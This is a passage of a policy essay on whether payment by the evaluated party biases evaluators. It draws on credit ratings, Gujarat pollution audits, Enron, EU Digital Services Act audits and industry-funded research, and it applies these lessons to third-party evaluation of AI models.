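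All three agencies charged issuers throughout the period, so the study can't isolate the effect of payment. At most it shows that competing for paying clients makes the problem worse. Shopping for ratings probably wasn't the reason, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think the two agencies took less care of their reputations because they had less future profit to protect. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after allowing for hidden differences between industries.

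*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) takes the most direct approach, comparing Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which investors pay through subscriptions. Rapid Ratings ranked credit risk more accurately and identified the danger of default sooner. Moody's was slower even after the comparison accounted for its efforts to keep ratings stable.

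Two agencies differ in much more than who pays them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of payment. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Someone who compared Egan-Jones with only one of these agencies could have concluded either that issuer-paid agencies are stricter or that they are more lenient. The result for Rapid Ratings therefore shows that an agency funded by subscriptions can do good work, but not that Moody's would improve if it switched to subscriptions.

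*Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses records from India of what issuers paid rating agencies for services other than ratings. Agencies that sold such services to an issuer rated it about 0.3 steps higher than other agencies did. Those issuers also defaulted more often, so it is unlikely that the agencies rated them higher because they knew them better. Both effects grew with the amount paid. Accenture is in a similar position because it has a joint business with Anthropic. The Indian results suggest that a rule about evaluation fees should also cover an evaluator's other business with the developer.

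### The case for letting issuers pay

*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020) defends the current system. Mandel wrote it for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with roots in Bill Clinton's wing of the Democratic Party. The study names no sponsor. For his main evidence, he took the ratings that Moody's and S&P had in 2006 on securities in the two markets that failed worst in the crisis, and counted how many of those securities had defaulted ten years later.

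| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Mandel is right that mortgage securities with higher ratings did better than those with lower ratings, even in a disaster, though for CDOs the ratings barely separated medium grade from junk. But many buyers and regulators used ratings as a measure of absolute risk, and about a fifth of the securities with the best grade defaulted. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way, by correctly ranking one model as safer than another when neither was safe enough to release.

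Mandel also argues that investors can protect themselves. Most want ratings from more than one agency, and he cites research showing that they demand higher interest on bonds whose ratings look too generous. That helps skeptical buyers, but capital rules based on ratings treat an overly generous AAA the same as any other AAA.

His case against making investors pay is better. An investor buying a bond gains from a harsh rating, which makes the bond cheaper, but once the investor owns it, a slow downgrade is better. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. This suggests that an agency may please investors who want risky, profitable bonds without having to hold the extra capital that a low rating would require. If this is right, laws that reward high ratings will corrupt ratings to some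 extent, whoever pays for them.

The other difficulty is that investors can use ratings without paying for them, a problem that began with photocopiers and has since grown. An agency that publishes its ratings has little to sell to subscribers, but keeping them private leaves everyone else less informed and less able to check the agency's record. GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* adds that issuers at least consistently want higher ratings, so people know how to allow for their interest. The editorial still calls for an end to payment by issuers, and proposes an agency owned and funded by the banks that arrange and trade bonds.

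These are good reasons not to hand the bill to investors. They don't explain why the issuer should choose the agency.

### The board that Congress nearly created

In 2010 Al Franken, a Democratic senator, proposed that issuers of structured securities, such as mortgage securities and CDOs, should still pay for ratings but no longer choose the agency that gave each security its first one. A board with a majority of investors would have assigned that agency. It could have used a lottery, or given more work to agencies with better records. Issuers could still have bought additional ratings from any agency. In May the Senate voted 64 to 35 to add the plan to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act.

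House and Senate negotiators replaced Franken's proposed board with a study. The final act required the SEC to examine the idea and then to set up Franken's system, or a better one, if it thought the public interest required it. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 without choosing a system, and the SEC held a public discussion the next year but never created a board. One of its advisory committees considered the subject again in 2019 and 2020, but issuers continued to pay for their ratings.

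Mandel lists the main objections. An agency that is sure of its share of the work has little reason to do more than an average job. Somebody has to decide which agencies may take part and which to drop, and it takes a full credit cycle to see which ones were accurate. A government gatekeeper might also favor agencies that rate the government's own debt generously.

The board could have dealt with the first problem by assigning more work to the best agencies, as Franken's plan allowed, but it would then have faced the second. It would have needed a measure of accuracy that produced results within a few years and that agencies couldn't game. This seems a real difficulty but hardly a decisive one, because issuers don't wait for a full credit cycle when they choose an agency either, and they care much less about accuracy than a board of investors would.

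Congress and the SEC also tried gentler remedies. Dodd-Frank told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. An SEC rule made issuers share their data with agencies they hadn't hired, so that those agencies could publish competing ratings. GlobalCapital reported that this rule achieved little because few agencies wanted to work unpaid. The Justice Department and several states sued over pre-crisis ratings, and S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's for nearly $864 million in 2017. Issuers still pay for most ratings, and critics still doubt that fear of penalties or lost reputation is enough to keep the agencies honest, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes.

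### How far the comparison with AI holds

Thousands of companies issue bonds, so a rating agency can risk offending almost any one of them, while an evaluator with only a handful of possible clients cannot. Agencies also rate corporate bonds without the issuer's consent, which they can do because listed companies publish their accounts. Issuers of mortgage securities could avoid a rating by withholding the data, and ratings failed in that market. Anyone can likewise test a released AI model, but a developer can withhold access to its unreleased models and internal records, as mortgage issuers could withhold their data.

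Issuers wanted high ratings partly because the law barred many investors from buying anything else. An AI developer gains some goodwill from a favorable evaluation but can usually release a model without one, so the pressure on evaluators should be lower for now than it was on rating agencies. It would rise sharply if a government let companies release a model as soon as any approved evaluator had passed it. Developers would then want passes as badly as banks wanted AAA ratings, and changing who pays the evaluators would solve only part of the problem.

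**Non-profit status.** The three big agencies were businesses, and together they doubled their revenue to more than $6 billion between 2002 and 2007. METR and Transluce have no shareholders to demand such growth. That probably helps, but the ratings studies don't show how much, because they only compare companies with other companies. Accenture and Irregular are companies, like the agencies, so the evidence applies to them more directly.

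**How soon errors show.** Agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they are due, and Becker and Milbourn note that a rating's accuracy usually can't be fully checked until then. The mortgage ratings failed within a year or two, and people could see the failure because thousands of securities rated on the same scale went bad. An error in an AI evaluation could come to light within days of a release or never. Evaluators also publish few reports, in different formats and about different models. Jiang and colleagues could detect a bias of a fifth of a rating category only because Moody's had graded the same bonds. To find a bias that small in AI evaluations, researchers would need two evaluators with different payers to grade many of the same models on the same scale.

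## What happens when companies hire their own auditors?

Researchers in the ratings studies had to infer bias from later defaults or from another agency's grades. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured it directly in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending a second team to repeat auditors' pollution readings at the same factories a few days later. They also picked about half the factories at random and stopped them from choosing and paying their own auditors. Their experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, is probably the best evidence on the effect of that change.

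### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections were not controlling industrial pollution. It ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

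The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose the right to work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

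The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The other 240 went on hiring their own. The researchers paid each assigned auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors, judged by the re-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

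Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of those ordinary plants without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

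Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some cheating probably continued, because 39% of the assigned auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

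Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

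Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The board's penalties explain why. The board threatened a plant with closure or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Honest reports changed behavior where a bad report was likely to bring one of these penalties. An accurate evaluation of an AI model may similarly achieve little if no regulator or customer would act on a bad result.

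### Which change did the work?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the measures separately, and they argue that each would be weak alone. A plant that chose its auditor could still look for a lenient one, even if the auditor's fee came from a central pool. An assigned auditor whom nobody checked could take a bribe, or keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

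There is weaker evidence on the effects of individual changes. Assigned auditors became eligible for an accuracy bonus a year after the other changes began, and the pollution they reported jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The bonus is the most likely cause, though something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have worked without the other changes. Among auditors whom plants had hired in the usual way, those with a recently re-checked client reported more accurately.

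The Gujarat experiment is therefore not proof that assignment works. The fee also nearly doubled. The money came from funds the researchers had raised, so the experiment didn't test a pool that the plants paid into. Gujarat's government has since created something closer to that. J-PAL reports that since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random and the plants have paid a fixed cost. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the 2025 national rules also require random selection, but Mongabay India (2025) notes that they leave payment to later guidelines.

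AI evaluation is harder to reform in this way. Gujarat's auditors took standard measurements in a day, and a second team could repeat them. An embedded evaluator spends months learning how a company works, and anyone re-checking its conclusions would need similar access. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing, each assignment should last longer than a year. The reform may also achieve less in AI evaluation, since nobody has accused METR or Apollo of inventing data. Rules that stop fabrication might do less to stop an evaluator from softening its wording or avoiding certain questions.

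### Who pays the factory inspector

Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass inspections of working conditions. Sometimes the brand pays for the inspection and sometimes the supplier does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 inspections at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Their summary reports that inspectors found fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also found fewer when someone on the team had inspected that supplier before, and when the team had less experience or training.

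This wasn't an experiment, so the suppliers that paid may have had better factories. A supplier that volunteers to pay for an inspection may expect to pass it. Returning inspectors may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones they reported last time. But the pattern is consistent with inspectors tending to please whoever pays them, and it appears across a much wider range of countries and industries than the Gujarat results. Brands aren't neutral either, because they want to avoid a scandal but may not want to lose a cheap supplier.

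### Enron and the law that followed

Financial auditors have much more to lose than Gujarat's auditors did, because they work for large firms with valuable reputations and investors can sue them. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron, a Texas energy company, had concealed debts and inflated its profits.

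In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Andersen could have managed without the $52 million, which was less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account had more at stake.

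Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and employees. The risk of collapse, about the worst penalty a firm can suffer, had not made Andersen strict with Enron.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

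| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Often the managers whose accounts it checks | A committee of directors independent of management |
| What else the auditor may sell the client | Most kinds of consulting | No bookkeeping, design of financial systems or internal auditing, among other services; tax work if the committee approves |
| How long the lead partner may stay | Seven years, under the profession's own rules | Five years |
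| Who inspects the auditor | Another accounting firm | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which a compulsory fee on listed companies pays for |

The last change, a new board to oversee auditors, was the most radical. Under the old system, Deloitte reviewed Andersen's work and passed it around the time Enron collapsed. The new board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the largest audit firms every year, and can fine them. But a listed company still pays its auditor and can replace it. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea.

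It is hard to tell whether audits improved, because the act changed the rules for every listed company at once, just after a wave of scandals had already frightened auditors. Foreign companies listed in the United States offer a better test, since some governments let American inspectors in and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in the two groups of countries in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. These differences did not exist before the inspections began. This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter, even when the client still chooses and pays them.

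Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. The board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks risky audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Auditors can also cheat if they know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after staff used stolen lists of upcoming inspections to revise old audit work. Gujarat's unannounced visits avoided that problem.

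The evidence for banning auditors from selling other services to their clients is weaker than one might expect after Enron. In 2002, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress and found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail. Another study that year, by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, did link such fees to signs that companies were managing their reported earnings, but later researchers disputed its methods. Auditors may be careful about bankruptcy warnings because a missed bankruptcy quickly becomes public and invites lawsuits. If so, the reassuring result applies less well to AI, where a missed danger may not come to light for years. In India, credit rating agencies did give more lenient ratings to companies that gave them other business.

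### The auditors of Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT

The European Union requires company-hired audits in an industry much closer to AI. Its Digital Services Act covers matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Online platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month must hire an auditor every year to check whether they obey the act, and must publish the report. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to hire such an auditor, although the act wasn't written to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

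Under the act's independence rules, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no auditor may stay for more than ten years in a row, as Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. The auditor also can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months if those services relate to the matters it audits, according to the text of the act reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform still chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one next year.

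Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. According to Zornetta, many of the accounting firms already did business with the platforms. KPMG staff write in Compact's *From regulation to reality* that 18 of the 19 reports contained adverse or qualified opinions. However, one shortcoming was enough to prevent a clean result. The auditors gave a conclusion for each duty under the act, and Zornetta's counts of these conclusions show how much the reports varied.

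| Service and auditor | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Maps (EY) | 70 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| X (FTI Consulting) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

Deloitte's report on Booking.com shows that a large accounting firm can judge a paying client harshly. Wikipedia may have earned its perfect score by obeying every rule, or its auditor may have been lenient. Readers can't tell which, because nobody repeated a sample of the audits as the engineers did in Gujarat.

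Researchers who have read the reports are mostly disappointed, more by what the auditors declined to judge than by false statements. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including protecting minors and assessing the risks its service creates for society. EY said the Commission was already investigating those matters and might have evidence that EY lacked. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) finds nothing in the act that permits this. The accounting firms' industry group had recommended the practice. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

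The auditors also let clients define the standard. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but does not define "frequently". Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations, so it used Meta's definition, which starts at seven violations in a year. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give an opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or worked, so even an accurate report can tell readers little about the platform.

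*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The researchers want auditors to run simulated accounts and record what the algorithms show them, instead of relying on the company's documents. They cite a study of accounts that had never commented. For 34% of the videos TikTok showed those accounts, it gave the reason that they had commented on similar videos. An auditor who only read TikTok's explanations would not have known that these were false.

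Who pays the auditors doesn't explain all of this. The law is vague, the auditors had no earlier audits to follow, and an auditor assigned by the Commission would also have had to decide what "frequently" means. But what happened to X's auditor does seem to result from letting the company choose. FTI Consulting was the only auditor in the first round to fail a platform on its handling of risks to society, and it did so while the Commission was investigating. X rejected FTI's recommendations and replaced it with BDO, a member of the same industry group as the large firms. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, as the group advises. Albert notes that the act doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, and nobody outside X knows why it switched. Even so, any auditor that wants to keep a platform as a client will have noticed that X replaced FTI after a failed audit.

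Strict auditors don't always lose the client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. But a strict auditor can still be wrong. FTI found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to provide this access.

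### What seems to matter

| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Can the company replace it? | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | Yes | The pollution board, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | No | Engineers, in unannounced visits |
| American company audits since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Yes | A public inspectorate |
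| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | Yes | No regular inspectorate |

When contracts last a year, the power to choose an auditor is almost the same as the power to dismiss it, so a regulator that assigned evaluators would also have to control renewals.

The American compromise of letting a company's independent directors choose its auditor suits AI less well than accounting. Those directors answer to shareholders, who are the people false accounts would harm. Most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not shareholders, and a developer's directors have no duty to choose an evaluator on their behalf.

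Limiting how long an auditor may stay looks like a poor substitute for having a third party assign the auditor. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings were false. If the company picks the replacement, it also gets a regular chance to choose someone more lenient.

The case for restricting auditors' other business with their clients rests more on Enron and the Indian ratings than on studies of American auditors. But a ban does little harm where other qualified firms are available, and the other business can be worth far more than the audit fee. The European rule would be too narrow for AI developers. It might allow an arrangement like Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, if selling Claude to other companies didn't count as related to what is being evaluated.

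Checking the auditor's work has the strongest support. It appears to have worked in Gujarat and in the foreign companies' audits, even though the client still chose and paid the auditor in the foreign companies' case. For embedded evaluation, the developer would have to let in a second team, with little notice and the same access, to repeat a random part of the first team's work. A developer could refuse unless a contract or law required it to agree. The cost would probably be small compared with that of the evaluation itself if the second team repeated only a fifth of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

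## Does industry money change what researchers and critics say?

Unlike auditors, university researchers and campaigners usually have no contract with the company they examine, but many accept money from the industry they study or from a foundation it set up. In medicine, studies paid for by a product's maker favor the product more often than other studies do. There is much less evidence on AI, because most researchers have counted who took industry money without checking what the recipients then concluded.

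### Drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

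Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and kept track of them afterward. They did better on blinding, or keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who graded trials with a standard checklist could have given the sponsored ones higher marks and still been misled. The same could happen with AI evaluations if readers judged them only by their stated methods.

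Lundh and colleagues attribute the difference in results to bias, but companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. That probably explains some of the difference, but it doesn't explain well why the review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found that, among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, three of the four paid for by the sweetener industry had favorable results, compared with one of the 23 with no known industry funding. Better products can't explain the difference, because the reviewers were all judging the same kind of product, but four reviews is a tiny sample. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias by the usual measures, so a reader could not have used those measures to tell which ones to distrust.

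The pattern also has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs showed larger benefits when companies hadn't paid for the research. The sponsored studies still reached favorable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 for the others), although chance could explain that difference.

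Industry funding might bias results a little less when other funders share the cost. Among the most cited recent trials with industry funding, 92% favored the sponsor's product when industry paid for everything and 80% did when someone else also contributed, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. But 80% is still high, and trials that attract other funders may differ in ways that explain the gap.

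### How an honest study can favor its sponsor

TranspariMED (2017) lists two of the methods the Cochrane reviewers described: framing the question and selectively reporting favorable results. A company can compare its new drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the drug they already prescribe. It can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Neither method requires falsifying anything, and a checklist applied to the published trials won't reveal the unpublished one.

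Technology companies have similar choices. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical standards in several studies by Meta's researchers. A common test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if the answer is below 5%. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers used a threshold of 10%. A collaboration on the 2020 American election used a stricter method, which corrects for the number of things tested. The researchers estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of getting a result at least that large by chance was 1.5% before the correction, which would normally count as significant, but 7.6% after it, and they reported no significant effect.

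The correction was good practice, and the election study alone would have given readers no reason to object. The problem is visible only when the two studies are compared, because evidence of a benefit had to meet a lower standard than evidence of a possible harm.

The choice of what to measure can matter just as much. A study by Twitter, now X, found that people shared misleading posts less once the posts had notes written by users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had already happened before the notes appeared. Measuring total sharing would have made the notes look much less useful.

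A sponsor can also influence a field without pressuring any of its researchers. Suppose ten scientists study a product, and five of them doubt that it does much harm. If a company funds only those five, they will publish more papers and train more students than the other five, and in time their view will look like the mainstream one. Philosophers of science call this "industrial selection". A contract that guarantees editorial freedom can't prevent it, because the company still chooses who gets the contract.

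A funder can influence what research says by choosing the subject as well as the researcher. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity, which is a real effect. An AI developer could likewise fund excellent research on how people misuse chatbots and very little on whether its own design choices make misuse easy.

### The tobacco industry's foundations

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, American tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a committee to fund independent research. By 1986 the committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, said it had given more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers (Abdalla and Abdalla, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, 2020).

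Distinguished scientists advised the council, and much of the research was good. But lawyers often chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. The industry still got credit for it. In a 1990 trial over the harm done by cigarettes, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

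Legal settlements closed the council and two similar bodies in the late 1990s. Philip Morris International, which those settlements did not bind, announced a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, in September 2017 and promised it about $80 million a year for twelve years. The foundation was formally independent, but *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) found that its funding agreement required it to focus on "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less dangerous products, such as the heated tobacco that Philip Morris sells. The original agreement called the foundation "free from influence" by the company, and a 2020 revision changed this to "free from improper influence".

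The foundation's research stayed within those limits. Legg and colleagues found papers that blamed smoking on health officials, the media and smokers' own habits. They also found explanations of why people smoke that left out what tobacco companies do. This doesn't prove that Philip Morris distorted any finding, because someone who sincerely believed in harm reduction would have funded much of the same work. But once the agreement had fixed the subject, the company had little need to interfere with the findings.

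Formal separation didn't win the foundation much trust. The World Health Organization refused to work with it two weeks after the announcement (WHO, 2017). The deans of 17 North American schools of public health followed in January 2018, according to *Heated tobacco products*. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the rejection entirely to the foundation's funding and its role as a proxy for the industry, not to its positions. Such a funder has trouble gaining credibility because the researchers who could provide it are the most likely to turn down its grants.

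Industry money that passes through a foundation can also go undisclosed. In a 2020 article on smoking during the pandemic, a doctor declared that neither he nor his research center had received tobacco industry money. The journal's *Correction* (2021) disclosed that the center had grants from the foundation, which Philip Morris funded. The doctor may have thought his statement was true, since no tobacco company had paid the center directly.

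### Technology companies and academic research

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies to tobacco companies partly to provoke, and they acknowledge the comparison is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and nobody has found documents showing that they fund universities to mislead. Researchers have instead measured how common the funding is.

Abdalla and Abdalla found that, of the 149 computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had received such funding, and 32 of the 33 had some financial tie, including past jobs and graduate scholarships. But they couldn't trace the funding of another 118 professors, so the share of all professors with direct funding could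 be from 29% to 73%. They also counted a grant from early in someone's career the same as one paying for their current work.

The figure is lower for conference papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of those published from 2018 to 2022, about 10% acknowledged industry funding. This is a minimum because it counts only funding that authors disclosed, and the data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers that acknowledged no funding. This shows that the sponsored work is influential, but it doesn't show bias, since companies may pick good researchers or give them more computing power.

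Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined authors' employers in 58,687 papers on how computers process language. About 28% of the papers had at least one author from industry, and the share was more than a third in 2024. They take no position on whether industry involvement does harm. They propose only that the field's main association require authors to declare conflicts of interest, as journals already do.

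*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an effect. The researchers looked at 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment linking the authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of all the papers revealed one. Of the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

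Papers with industry ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would fit companies steering attention from their products to their users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people already interested in those topics. They also define ties broadly, so one author's grant from Microsoft could mark a paper about Twitter as tied. Half the papers had a tie, but only 21% of authors did.

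Unlike the drug reviews, none of these studies compares what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question. Such a comparison would be hard because AI research rarely has a standard question, whereas thousands of drug trials test whether a treatment works and report the results in similar ways. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that outsiders can't get the data needed to study risks after release, while the companies that have the data gain from playing those risks down. The evidence so far shows only that AI research has the conditions that produced bias in medicine, with weaker rules on disclosure.

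### A critic of Google at New America

Researchers can do useful work without ever criticizing the company that funds them, but a watchdog has to be free to criticize anyone, including its donors. The best-documented test of that freedom took place at New America, a Washington think tank. By 2017, Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had together given New America about $20 million.

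Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a New America program that argued that companies such as Google had become too powerful. In June 2016 he was about to hold a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak on the subject. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, quotes an email from the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, telling Lynn to "just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others". She also wrote that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

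A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, and Lynn published a statement praising the decision. Schmidt complained to Slaughter, according to the *New York Times*. Within days she told Lynn his whole team would have to leave. She wrote in an email that this was "in no way based on the content of your work" but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole" (quoted from the *Times* in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*). Lynn went to the newspaper, and New America fired him at the end of August.

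The two sides disagree about why Lynn lost his job. Lynn insisted in emails obtained by The Intercept (2017) that Google's reaction had cost him the position. In a statement published by New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for his removal "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's repeated failure to be open and collegial. Schmidt also denied any connection, Farrell notes in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*. A consultant later interviewed nearly 40 people for New America's board and reported that most employees he spoke to trusted the organization's independence and did not think a funder had forced Lynn out. This supports Slaughter's account, although staff who still worked for her had reason to be tactful.

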